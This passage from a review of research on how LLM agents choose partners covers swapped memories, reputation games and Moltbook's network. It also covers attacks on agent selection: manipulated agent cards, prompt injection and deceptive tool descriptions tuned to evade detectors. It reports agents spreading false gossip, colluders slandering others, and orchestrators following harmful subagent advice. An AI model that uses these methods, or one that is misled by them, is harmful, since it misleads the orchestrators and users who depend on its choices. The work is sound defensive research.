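Alisch and colleagues also tested how much an agent's behaviour depends on its persona and how much on its memory. In a separate world, they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They used a set of personality tests to score agents on a scale where 0 was the centre of the ordinary population and 1 was the authoritarian agent at its most extreme.

| Persona | Memory | Average position |
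|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

Either the persona or the memory alone moved an ordinary agent more than half of the way. The two middle rows are averages over 20 swaps, but every swap involved the same authoritarian agent, and a different one might change the balance between persona and memory.

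Ties can follow an agent's memory when it is moved to another account. In a running world, Alisch and colleagues swapped the memories and conversation histories of two ordinary agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, who each had a different lasting partner. They left the agents' personas in place and let the world run for another 24 hours. In an unaltered continuation, Leonard's partner Mary addressed 574 messages to Leonard's account. After the swap, Mary addressed none to it and 30 to Jacquelynn's account, which now held Leonard's memory. Jacquelynn's account had previously written only to its own partner. After the swap, it sent 10% of its messages to that partner and 37% to Leonard's old partners.

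This is a single example, but if an agent's attachments are stored as text, changing that text can change whom it consults even when its instructions stay the same. A developer who reviews only the prompts would miss the change.

### Results that did not carry over

Alisch and colleagues repeated the simulation with other collections of personas and other models:

| Model and personas | Runs | Lasting partners per agent | Do particular pairs recur more than chance? | Does matching tone help? |
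|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, Nemotron (the main runs) | 10 | 3.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5, PersonaHub | 5 | About 5 | Not detected | Clearly only for emotions |
| Qwen3.5, Anthology | 5 | About 5 | Not detected | Only for emotions |
| Qwen3.5, Twin-2K-500 | 5 | 13 | Not detected | No |
| Llama 4 Scout, Nemotron | 10 | 2.6 | No | No |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Nemotron | 1 | 23 | Not testable | Yes, in that run |
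| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Nemotron | 1 | 39 | Not testable | No |

Five runs are too few to show whether the same pairs recur, since the effect in the main runs also disappears in most subsets of five. The ten runs with Llama 4 Scout, a model from 2025, are stronger evidence. No pair became lasting in four or more of them, although an effect as large as the one in the main runs would have produced about 3.7 such pairs. Agents do not even always narrow their contacts to a few partners. Those running on Gemini 3.8 Flash kept lasting contact with 39 of 49 possible partners.

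The Llama 4 Scout results also show most clearly that a single run can mislead. In the first run, pairs with matching emotions became lasting at 1.39 times the usual rate, which looked like a stronger effect than the original one. The average over all ten runs was 1.04, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

### Random baselines and coached ties

A pattern that appears in every run can still have a trivial cause. If a few agents write to almost everyone, they will share many contacts and receive many replies by chance. To account for this, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental evidence on the emergent social network patterns of LLM-driven multi-agent system*, compared the final network with random ones in which each agent kept its number of incoming and outgoing links but the links led elsewhere. For example, links from A to B and from C to D might become links from A to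 D and from C to B. They did nine runs of 150 rounds, each with 64 agents on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. After an interaction, the model could raise or lower the strength of the relationship by up to three points, on a scale from −100 to 100.

Agents that shared contacts formed new links with each other more often than in the random networks, and more links ran both ways. Differences in activity alone therefore do not explain triadic closure and reciprocity. But the platform assigned these agents to teams and preset some of their relationships at the start, and shared contacts led to new links more often within a community than across communities. The measure of reciprocal strength also ignores whether a relationship is positive, so two agents that strongly dislike each other count as a strong reciprocal pair.

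Chen and colleagues also report weaker ties inside larger teams, as in human organisations. They give no random baseline for this result, and arithmetic alone may explain it, because an agent that takes one action per round has less time for each teammate in a larger team.

In *Learning to Make Friends* (Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu, 2025), thirty agents on GPT-4o mini discussed climate change for 15 rounds, each taking three actions per round. They earned rewards for exchanging messages, encountering new topics, getting likes, being mentioned and answering others, and receiving warm messages. In some runs, a coach (another prompt to a language model) suggested what to do next.

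The strength of agent *u*'s tie to agent *v*, A_uv, starts at zero and changes after every round:

$$A_{uv} \leftarrow \begin{cases} A_{uv} + \min\{\Delta_{max},\; (1-A_{uv})\,[\,e-\xi\,]_+\} & \text{if } v \text{ engaged with } u \\ (1-\delta)\,A_{uv} & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

Here *e* scores the quality of the interaction, ξ is the minimum score that counts, Δ_max caps the increase and δ sets how fast an idle tie fades. If a tie has a strength of 0.4, *e* is 0.7, ξ is 0.2 and the cap is 0.2, the formula gives an increase of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The cap reduces this to 0.2, so the tie grows to 0.6. If *v* ignores *u* in the next round and δ is 0.1, the tie falls to 0.54. The score *e* rises with new information, mutual response, approval and a friendly tone. It does not measure whether *v* was right, so a charming agent that shares false news would still score well.

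Coaching sped up early progress on some of the goals, but the final rewards were much the same without it. Schneider and colleagues call the gains modest and note that they ran few replications. The final networks resembled human ones on several measures, but under the rule above, their density depended heavily on how strong a tie had to be to count as a link. A second version, in which a language model scored the text of the interactions, gave steadier results. The coach also makes the agents' choice of ties less free than it appears. It is prompted to give tips that name a user or the most-liked post as a target, and sending agents to the most-liked post encourages preferential attachment.

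### From free conversation to work

The simulated agents had no task, so no answer was right or wrong, and the simulation cannot show whether the agents that held others' attention deserved it. Alisch and colleagues expect broader networks to form when agents share a task, compete for resources or have to coordinate. Agents with a task can also drop a partner because its last answer was wrong, a reason the 50 simulated agents never had.

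The habit of staying with a partner may well carry over to agents that choose whom to consult. In the tests with track records described earlier, agents answering questions also settled on favourites within a few rounds, often on poor evidence. Alisch and colleagues' main runs suggest that such attachments can form without any reward, and the swap shows that they can persist through memory.

Developers can also use this method on working systems by running the same team on the same job ten times and seeing which links recur. A weak agent that becomes central in one run may have been lucky, but if it becomes central in eight, something in the set-up, such as its role prompt, is probably favouring it.

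### Reputation as a reason to keep or cut a tie

Reputation gives agents a reason to leave a bad partner, or to avoid one they have never met. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a system called RepuNet around it. In their runs, 20 agents on GPT-4o mini, half with selfish personas and half with cooperative ones, met in pairs. RepuNet then worked as follows:

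1. Each agent writes a verdict on the other, with a score from −1 to 1, and updates its view of its own reputation.
2. It decides whether to form or keep a link to the other, which makes future meetings more likely.
3. It may gossip about the other to a third agent. The listener rates how credible the gossip is, revises its own verdict and can cut an existing link. It cannot form a link to an agent it has never met.

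Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner nothing. In the second game, agents decide whether to join an energy-saving scheme that helps everyone but inconveniences its members. In the third, one agent invests money with another, which can honour or break its promise to share the proceeds. The table shows the rates of cooperation at the end, averaged over five runs:

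| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two other models gave similar results. Cooperative agents formed dense clusters and left the defectors isolated. It is less clear how much cutting ties contributed. Agents with RepuNet also track their own reputation, which may have encouraged them to behave well regardless of partner. A condition that kept reputation but assigned partners at random would separate the two effects, but none was included.

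*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes close to that missing condition with its system, ALIGN. In the main game, software pairs the agents at random, and no two meet twice. The donor in each pair can give up 1 point so that the recipient gains 5. The recipient then publishes a message about the donor in one of five tones: praise, neutral comment, mockery, complaint or harsh criticism. Gossip therefore affects whether an agent helps its assigned partner but has no effect on which partner it is assigned.

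Suppose that agents refuse to help anyone with a reported refusal, and that each agent alternates between giving and receiving. If helping costs *c* and brings the recipient *b*, and a point in the next round is worth γ points now, then an agent that keeps helping gets

$$-c + \gamma b - \gamma^2 c + \gamma^3 b - \dots = \frac{\gamma b - c}{1-\gamma^2}$$

whereas an agent that refuses gets nothing from then on. Helping pays if γ ≥ c/b, which is 0.2 in this game. Zhu and colleagues set γ to 0.99.

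Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped, and the other two helped in 8% and 36% of cases. With gossip, helping rates ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. When the prompt announced a final round, the reasoning models hardly ever helped even with gossip, as theory predicts for selfish players. The prompts told agents that the published message might affect how others treated them later, so the agents did not have to discover the value of a good reputation themselves.

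Another ALIGN test does involve choosing partners. Six buyers pick among six sellers or decline to buy, and sellers can save money by supplying poor goods. Agents generally earned more with public reviews than without them.

The agents in *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) are not language models. They are small networks that learn by reinforcement which action earns the most reward, and their gossip consists of numbers. An agent's opinion of another rises when it sees that agent cooperate and falls when the other defects against it while it cooperates. Agents then average their opinions with those of everyone within a set distance, as in the DeGroot model. The average opinion of an agent over recent rounds, E, becomes part of its reward:

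$$R = r + \beta E, \qquad -1 \le E \le 1$$

where *r* is what the agent earns in the game and β is 1. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with 15 agents in randomly drawn groups of five, agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds with reputation and learned to defect without it. How far the gossip travelled made little difference. The reward rule probably explains much of this. Defecting gains an agent 1 point per round in this game, while a fall from the best reputation to the worst costs it 2. Cooperation can therefore pay even if nobody shuns a defector.

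The reach of gossip mattered more in Harvest, a game in which ten agents move around a map and collect apples that regrow only where some are left. They can also temporarily knock one another out of play. The agents' movements determine who is near whom. Agents with reputation collected more than 110 apples each, compared with about 50 without it. Sharing opinions across the whole population gave the largest harvest but the lowest equality. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation then becomes a target for everyone and has little chance to recover.

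### How reputation can mislead

Wu and Silva assume that all gossip is truthful. The averaging rule would be fragile if some agents lied. Suppose ten agents share opinions with everyone, nine of them rate the tenth, and one of the nine always reports −1. If the other eight start at +1 and nobody sees the tenth agent act, those eight agents' opinion of the tenth falls to 0.78 after one round of averaging and below zero after six. The liar succeeds because the rule has the persuasion bias that DeMarzo and colleagues describe.

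False gossip also arises without an attacker. In one of ALIGN's games, an agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite thanked a donor for cooperating, although the donor had refused to help. In another case, an agent on Qwen3-235B had just received help from a donor, but accused it of defecting and advised everyone to withhold cooperation. Under the strict rule in the calculation above, that one message would permanently exclude an innocent agent. ALIGN's agents were more forgiving, since they could weigh a message against other reports and their own experience.

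Zhu and colleagues also added two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and slandered the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders. To defend themselves, ordinary agents need other evidence to compare with the gossip, and new agents have little of it.

RepuNet's gossip has a different weakness. In the energy-saving game, about 90% of it was positive, so praise carried little information. Suppose half of all agents are reliable, and 95% of the gossip about them is praise, compared with 85% for unreliable agents. Praise should then raise a listener's estimate that an agent is reliable from 50% to only 53%, while criticism should lower it to 25%. A listener that takes praise at face value will trust almost everyone. Rare criticism is much more informative, which makes false criticism more damaging. In RepuNet, criticism can make an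 agent lose a link immediately, while praise cannot gain it a link to a stranger.

A good reputation can also help an agent stay well regarded. RepuNet instructs listeners to trust gossip more when it comes from agents they think highly of. An agent that gains an early lead in reputation is therefore more credible when it praises its friends or disparages a rival, and the rival's denial counts for less. Ren and colleagues did not test what happens when a respected agent lies.

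These games also make it unusually easy to judge a partner. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can tell from its own score, within the round, whether the other player cooperated. An agent that asks where Alice's book is gets no such score, so it may recommend a confident but wrong source to other agents, who then have both the source's confidence and the recommendation as reasons to believe it. For reputation to reflect accuracy, agents would have to check an answer before rating its source, and tell others how they had checked it.

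## Tests of attacks on partner selection

An agent that picks a partner from among strangers has no reputation to consult and has not yet seen the candidate's work, so it must rely on a description that the candidate's owner wrote. A dishonest owner can use this description to mislead the agent about the candidate. Because the description enters the same context as the agent's own instructions, the owner can also use it to insert instructions for the agent.

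Suppose that an owner wants the trip planner from the earlier example to use its visa agent. The owner could write very different sorts of text:

- Honest salesmanship: an appealing list of the countries and visa types that the agent really covers.
- Exaggeration: an accuracy figure that nobody has measured, or a boast that the agent leads its field.
- A hidden instruction: text that addresses the language model reading the card and directs it to select this agent. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

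A reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether a claim of 98% accuracy was measured or exaggerated. Instructions to the reader are easier to recognise as manipulation, because an honest description has no reason to include them.

### What public agent cards contain

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort ten ways of manipulating an agent card into three groups by purpose:

| Purpose | Methods |
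|---|---|
| Manipulate selection | Instructions to the orchestrator; inflated or comparative claims; instructions to whatever program checks the card |
| Misrepresent capabilities | False skills; skills that are harmless singly but dangerous together; skills that don't fit the agent's stated purpose |
| Evade detection | Disguised characters; padding with harmless text; misleading addresses; missing or contradictory fields |

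To see what owners publish, researchers requested a card from 36.1 million internet domains. They found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. Two annotators labelled 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The annotators agreed on 300 cards before discussing their labels, and all ten disagreements were over whether a card was benign or suspicious.

The marketing text on one real card, for a cryptocurrency agent, included a request to be ranked first whenever an assistant recommends such tools. The request contained no obvious command, so it read much like ordinary promotion.

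Blatant manipulation was therefore rare on the public web, but the labels describe only the text of the agents' cards. Nobody ran the agents, so an agent with a benign card may still do poor work or steal data. The scan also missed cards in private registries. There are so few public agents that owners may not yet have enough rivals to make cheating worthwhile.

### How far wording moves a choice

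Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, had GPT-4o (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) choose an agent for each of 106 flight-booking requests. The candidates included two ticketing agents whose cards differed in a single respect:

| Difference between the cards | Preferred card | Average share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| One name was three times as long, with the same meaning | Shorter name | 96.7% |
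| One description repeated the same text three times | Longer description | 89.6% |
| One description was positive and the other negative | Positive description | About 98% |
| The descriptions were similar in tone | Slightly more positive description | 84% |

Avoiding an agent with a negative description is reasonable, but the preference for repeated text is harder to defend because the repetition added no information. When the models didn't choose the longer card in that trial, they chose a general-purpose agent, never the shorter card. Qiao and colleagues don't mention shuffling the candidates, so the order of the candidates may have contributed. The two agents were also equivalent apart from the wording, so the wording only had to break a tie.

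Most related research concerns tools. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, a model picks a tool by its name and description, much as an orchestrator picks an agent by its card. In *MPMA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five models from 2024 and 2025 choose between one manipulated tool and five competitors with the same function, so random choice would select the manipulated tool 16.7% of the time. When its description opened with a blunt claim of superiority, the models chose it almost every time.

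Subtler advertising had more varied effects. Across four styles, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the manipulated tool 92% of the time on average, DeepSeek-V3 79%, Qwen3-235B 74%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 63% and GPT-4o 22%. Text in the style of expert advice or user recommendations worked best, and every model except GPT-4o then chose the manipulated tool at least 95% of the time.

Exaggerated descriptions may become less effective when many tools use them. In one test with eight tools, six had manipulated descriptions and two had plain ones. DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash always picked a plain tool and gave its simplicity as their reason. The other two models still picked a manipulated one. The test covered only ten requests and one kind of tool, which reports the time.

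In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write many descriptions for a malicious tool, tested them on a simulated agent, and repeatedly improved the most successful ones. When they knew the target agent's field and tools, the final versions succeeded between 81% and just over 95% of the time, depending on the model. Asking a language model for an attractive description without this search succeeded 72% to 90% of the time. Without knowledge of the target, the full method's success rate fell to 83% for Gemma 3 27B, 77% for Llama 3.3 70B, 39% for Qwen2.5-32B and 23% for GPT-4o mini. All four models date from 2024 or 2025.

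A user would rarely have noticed these attacks. Agents running Gemma 3 27B completed 98.4% of their tasks and called the malicious tool in 95.6% of cases, so they must have done both in at least 94% of runs. The tool collected personal details that the agent's prompt had marked as confidential.

### Attacks on the search that comes first

A large registry contains too many descriptions for a model to read, so software first narrows them down. It often turns the request and each description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks the descriptions by how closely their lists align with the request's, using the same formula that Alisch and colleagues applied to agents' tone. This ranking determines which descriptions the model sees, and an attacker can write a description to rank highly.

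He, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Description Deception Attack against Task Routing in Internet of Agents*, added one deceptive description to those of 527 real tools and ran 900 exam questions through five search methods. The deceptive entry came first for 50% to 75% of the questions, depending on the method, and for 98% of the algebra questions under one of them. Descriptions that merely exaggerated came first for only 7% to 44%, presumably because praise does little to bring a description closer to a question's subject.

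The choice of questions probably inflates these rates. The questions came from MMLU, but the real tools did everyday jobs such as drawing charts. An honest algebra tutor might therefore also have come first for algebra questions. The test shows that one entry can come first across a whole subject when it has few close competitors.

### Results on newer models

Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, repeated several earlier attacks on newer models and added their own, which aims for natural-sounding text. Each fake tool imitated one real tool, and the model saw both among ten. If only those two suited the request, a random choice between them would pick the fake half the time. On tools from real MCP platforms, the fakes won this often:

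| Type of description | GPT-5 (2025) | Qwen3.8-27B (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising, as in Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 36% | 25% |
| Repeated improvement, as in Mo and colleagues | 67% | 74% |
| Open orders to select the tool | 81% | 72% |
| Natural-sounding text, with repeated improvement | 92% | 75% |

The advertising method did worse than chance (50%) here, so its high success rates on some older models do not reliably predict its performance on newer ones. The natural-sounding method remained effective. In a further test where three real tools suited the request, the fake tool was still chosen 76% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

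Newer models seem to resist some attacks through tool descriptions better than older ones. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average success rates of three such attacks fell from 74% to 59%, from 52% to 39% and from 35% to 17%. Attacks on the mechanism that registers tools hardly weakened, because they exploit a flaw in the protocol that a model cannot fix by reading more carefully.

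Most tests so far have had agents choose between near-equal candidates. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) gave the honest candidate an advantage. In each of 72 cases, an agent had to install one of two software packages, and the registry's own data, such as the date of the last update, favoured the honest one. The attacker's description contained one false statement about the state of the rival package and no instructions. GPT-5.5 never chose the attacker's package, but Claude Opus 5 did so in 43 cases (60%). Across thirteen models, the attack succeeded in 51% of decisions, with rates for individual models ranging from zero to nearly 100%. A single false statement can therefore outweigh good evidence, even for some models from 2026.

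Labels can have a similar effect. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test called *TrustFork*, in which an orchestrator delegated work to four subagents, one of which had a harmful goal. Swapping the model families displayed for the subagents, without changing the models behind them, nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the harmful subagent's response. The experiments on choosing friends had not tested this kind of label.

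Orchestrators acted on the harmful advice in 72% of cases on average, even after another subagent contradicted it. The rate was 49% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 92% for Kimi-K3 when both ran in the same agent software. Few runs reached this point. Mao and colleagues count 760, out of 27,826, in which the harmful subagent kept its authority after a contradiction.

### Checking cards before an orchestrator reads them

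Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a checker, SecCard, that inspects a card in layers. Software first confirms that the required fields are present. Fixed rules then look for signs such as disguised characters, unsupported superlatives and skills that don't match the description. Finally, a separate language model judges the meaning of the text. This model has no tools or memory, so an instruction in the card can at most cause a wrong verdict. It receives at most 6 kilobytes of a card, which covers over 95% of the public cards in full.

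They tested nine models as the judge. For one test, they took 60 benign public cards and made ten altered copies of each, one for every method of manipulation. For another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 260 manipulated cards from scratch. The table gives results for five of the judges:

| Judge | Altered copies caught | False alarms on the 60 originals | Synthetic cards caught | False alarms on all 282 benign public cards |
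|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 0% | 70.8% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% | 14.9% |

The best judge's false-alarm rate of 1.7% reflects one false alarm in 60 cards. The larger set of public cards gives a better estimate. In that set, GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but also 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its alarms were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 and nearly half of the benign cards, which would exclude many honest agents from the market.

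Inflated claims were harder to catch than hidden instructions. On the synthetic cards, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 97% of the hidden instructions but only 57% of the inflated claims. GPT-5.4-mini caught 97% and 31%. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues measured only whether a judge flagged the text, not whether the same cards would have misled an orchestrator. They left testing against attackers that adapt to the judge to future work.

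Attackers who aim for natural wording can largely escape detectors of this kind. Dai and colleagues ran five detectors on their natural-sounding descriptions, and none flagged more than 4.25%, though one of them had flagged 85% of the descriptions with open orders. People did no better at spotting the natural-sounding fakes. When they ranked six descriptions from most to least suspicious, the fakes had an average rank of 4.00 and the genuine descriptions 4.03. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had language models judge their advertising text after a program had reworked it to look innocent. The models flagged between 0% and 5% of it, compared with 10% of the original, honest descriptions.

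Defensive instructions in an agent's prompt also give limited protection. Mo and colleagues told agents to reject tools that looked hostile or abnormal. When the attacker knew the agent's field, this lowered the attack success rate by less than seven percentage points for every model. It helped more against attackers without that knowledge, lowering the rate by 6 to 22 points.

### What a signature proves

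An owner signs a card by using a secret key to compute a code, called a signature, from the card's exact text. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but it proves the card's origin only if they also know whose key it is.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, asked five models from 2024 and 2025 to pick the genuine card from a set that also contained ten close imitations. The models failed about 82% of the time, only a little better than the 91% expected from guessing. Signatures would help, because software could identify the genuine card by checking them against a list of known owners.

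A signature shows who signed a text but provides no evidence that the signer is honest. Louck and colleagues attached valid signatures to the packages containing false claims about a rival, and the attack still worked in 69 of 72 cases, compared with all 72 without signatures. In half of the cases, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

Signatures don't cover an agent's behaviour either, so an agent with undisclosed functions could carry a valid one. Li, Chu and colleagues added such an agent, with a harmless-looking card, to each of three multi-agent systems. None of the systems detected it, and their scores on ordinary tasks fell. In healthcare, for example, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.60.

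### Limiting what a candidate can claim

One way to reduce the power of wording is to give the chooser structured fields, such as dates and prices, in place of free text. Louck and colleagues compared this with milder measures on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For each measure, they counted the attacks that still worked and the choices that changed when every description was honest:

| What the software did | Attacks that still worked | Honest choices that changed |
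|---|---|---|
| Named the publisher as the source of each description | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
| Also warned that nobody had checked the claims | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
| Marked the suspect sentence as unverified and told the model not to rely on it | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
| Removed the suspect sentence | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |
| Removed all free text | 0 of 72 | 21.0% |

Naming the publisher of a claim did not stop the attack, because the model repeated whose claim it was and then reasoned as if the claim were true. Removing all free text stopped the attack but also removed useful information. Most of the changed choices that the researchers inspected in a smaller sample were worse.

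Adding structured fields while keeping the free text is not enough. In another run, the model was prompted to decide by two registry fields that both favoured the honest package, but it still chose the attacker's package in 45 of 72 cases. The source of the fields also matters, because a package registry records the date of an update itself, whereas an agent's owner fills in every field of an agent card.

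Accurate description fields can improve agents' choices when nobody is attacking. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested adding each tool's cost and level of access to its description. The labels cut the share of cases in which Qwen3.5-397B chose a tool with more access than necessary from 38% to about 19%. A dishonest owner could defeat the measure by understating the tool's access, unless the platform assigned the labels.

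Louck and colleagues propose a rule that depends on who makes a claim. Let *s* be the publisher, *u* the subject of the claim, *p* the type of claim, and A(p) the set of parties that the platform authorises to make claims of that type. The rule is

$$\text{allow the claim if } s = u \;\text{ or }\; s \in A(p)$$

Under this rule, a visa agent's owner could describe the agent's coverage but could not announce that a rival had closed down. The software can apply the rule without checking whether the rival has closed, although it needs a language model to identify what each sentence is about. When it removed the offending sentences and left all other descriptions unchanged, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. But the rule lets owners say anything about their own agents, including the exaggerations and deceptive skill descriptions used in most of the other tests.

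Of the three defences that Mao and colleagues tried, hiding the subagents' identities worked most consistently. Asking the orchestrator to verify before acting helped only when the surrounding software returned enough evidence for the check.

### Evidence from outside the card

An orchestrator can also judge a candidate by its work. For example, it could ask the visa agent ten questions with known answers before giving it a real task. An agent that is wrong 30% of the time would have a 97% chance of making at least one mistake. But an agent that causes trouble in only 1% of tasks would pass all ten questions 90% of the time, and one that recognises the test can behave perfectly until it is over. Abedini and colleagues' adaptive attackers behaved this way, so spot checks during real work are also needed.

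Verified track records extend such checks over many tasks. They are stronger evidence than praise from other agents, which colluders can invent, as the reputation games showed. In Chu and colleagues' tests, algorithms used such records better than language models did, so it may be better to have software rank candidates by verified results than to add those results to a page of persuasive text.

An independent registry could do this work once for all its users. Qiao and colleagues recommend a vetted registry, and Li, Chu and colleagues recommend that registries certify agents' identities and capabilities, but neither team tested its proposal. Vetting agents before they join would not be enough if the registry then ranked them by their own descriptions, because the attack by He and colleagues works on that kind of ranking. Ranking by verified results would remove this weakness, but the registry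 would then have to give new agents some work before they had any results.

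## What has been observed in deployed systems

In the attack tests, researchers chose the candidates and wrote the manipulated descriptions. Nobody has that control over a system in public use, so researchers can see which networks form but can rarely tell why.

### How agents meet on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. As on Reddit, agents post in topic communities, comment on one another's posts and vote. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, counted 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments from 183,565 accounts by the end of July. Only a quarter of these accounts ever commented. Activity peaked in the second week, and tens of thousands of accounts became inactive within two weeks of their first post. Many communities probably never received any posts. *Humans welcome to observe* reports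 12,209 communities before 1 February, but Di Ciocco and colleagues found posts in only 7,240 over the whole six months.

An agent on Moltbook follows a routine that the platform writes. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the owner installs a set of instructions, and the agent then fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes. Following the checklist, the agent looks at the feed and may comment or write a post. It chooses what to answer from the posts the feed shows it. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that 85.9% of first contacts between two agents came through a new post with fewer than ten upvotes. Mentions accounted for 0.8% and trending posts for 0.5%.

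### Who talks and who gets read

A comment suggests that its writer has read the post, so information has flowed from the author to the commenter. An agent's audience is therefore, roughly, the set of agents that comment on what it writes. (Most network studies of Moltbook draw the arrow the other way, from commenter to author.)

Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, mapped 1.54 million comments among 39,924 accounts. The median account had received comments from six others, and the best-connected one from 1,031. Writing comments was far more concentrated than receiving them. The busiest commenter wrote 120,969, or 8% of the total, while the most comments any account received was 4,320, about 0.3%.

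Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Social Network Topology in Reddit and Moltbook*, found the same imbalance in data up to 10 February. They measured how closely each network resembles a star in which one account comments on all the others. Moltbook scored 0.44 and Reddit 0.003. Moltbook's score implies that the busiest account had replied to about 44% of the others, while the median account had replied to nobody.

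Sodano and colleagues also simulated the loss of accounts. Removing accounts at random did little damage, but removing the best-connected ones, especially the busiest commenters, broke the network apart, much as in the Internet simulations that Newman reviewed. The practical meaning is different here, because other agents lose little information when an account that comments on everything it sees disappears.

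Attention was still unequal. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) reports that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions in a snapshot from 2 February. Whether attention is more unequal than on human platforms depends on the measure. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) reports greater inequality on Moltbook than in five human networks, with a Gini coefficient of 0.863 (0 means all members are equal and 1 means one member has everything). But that measure counts everyone who takes part in a thread, so frequent commenters raise the coefficient. Zhu, Tyson and Hui looked only at incoming links and found them less concentrated than Reddit's.

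A few agents also connected parts of the network that would otherwise have been far apart. In *MoltGraph* (2026), which covers 11,874 agents over 30 days, the top 1% accounted for 29% of engagement and 46% of betweenness, a measure of how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. But these positions may not last. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examined the network day by day and found no persistent "supernodes". If preferential attachment were strong, the same agents should have remained hubs. The lack of persistent supernodes and the small role of trending posts suggest that Moltbook's hubs arise more from the feed and high activity than from agents seeking out popular sources.

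### Few agents answer back

Estimates of reciprocity, the share of links that run both ways, vary widely. Li gives 1.1%, Zerhoudi and colleagues 3.3%, *Agents in the Wild* 4.1%, Zhu, Tyson and Hui 13.6%, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) 19.7%. Zhu, Tyson and Hui found 31.0% for Reddit.

The estimates differ partly because the studies define a link differently. If agent 2 comments on agent 1's post and agent 1 answers the comment, Zhu, Tyson and Hui count a mutual link, but Li also requires agent 1 to comment on one of agent 2's own posts. The dates matter too, since the highest estimate comes from the platform's first days, before a flood of automated comments on 5 February. All five estimates are below the figure for Reddit, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size. Di Ciocco and colleagues also found more one-way contact on Moltbook when they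 compared it with Reddit as it was in 2008, when Reddit was of similar size and had just let users create communities.

Errors go uncorrected when contact is one-way. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, so they would seldom have seen a correction. They also report that 64.6% of comments argued neither for nor against the post, so most would not have contained a correction. Votes added little information, because 97.3% of comments got no upvotes and only 1,084 out of 6.7 million got a downvote. An agent would have had almost no evidence of which peers were reliable.

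None of these studies measured whether the agents with large audiences were accurate. The limited evidence on which kinds of posts drew attention is not reassuring. *Agents in the Wild*, which covers nine days, reports that adversarial posts received six times the engagement of normal ones. Li found that posts on themes suggested in the platform's instructions, such as something the agent had helped its human with, averaged 38 upvotes, while other posts averaged fewer than eight.

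### What owners and the platform contributed

The security company Wiz, cited by Li, found an unprotected database showing that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. The news site 404 Media, also cited by Li, reported that the same flaw let anyone post as any agent. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) therefore warns that the platform had little or no means of verifying that an agent ran an account.

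Li tried to separate scheduled agents from prompted ones by the timing of their posts, using the coefficient of variation:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps between posts}}{\text{mean gap}}$$

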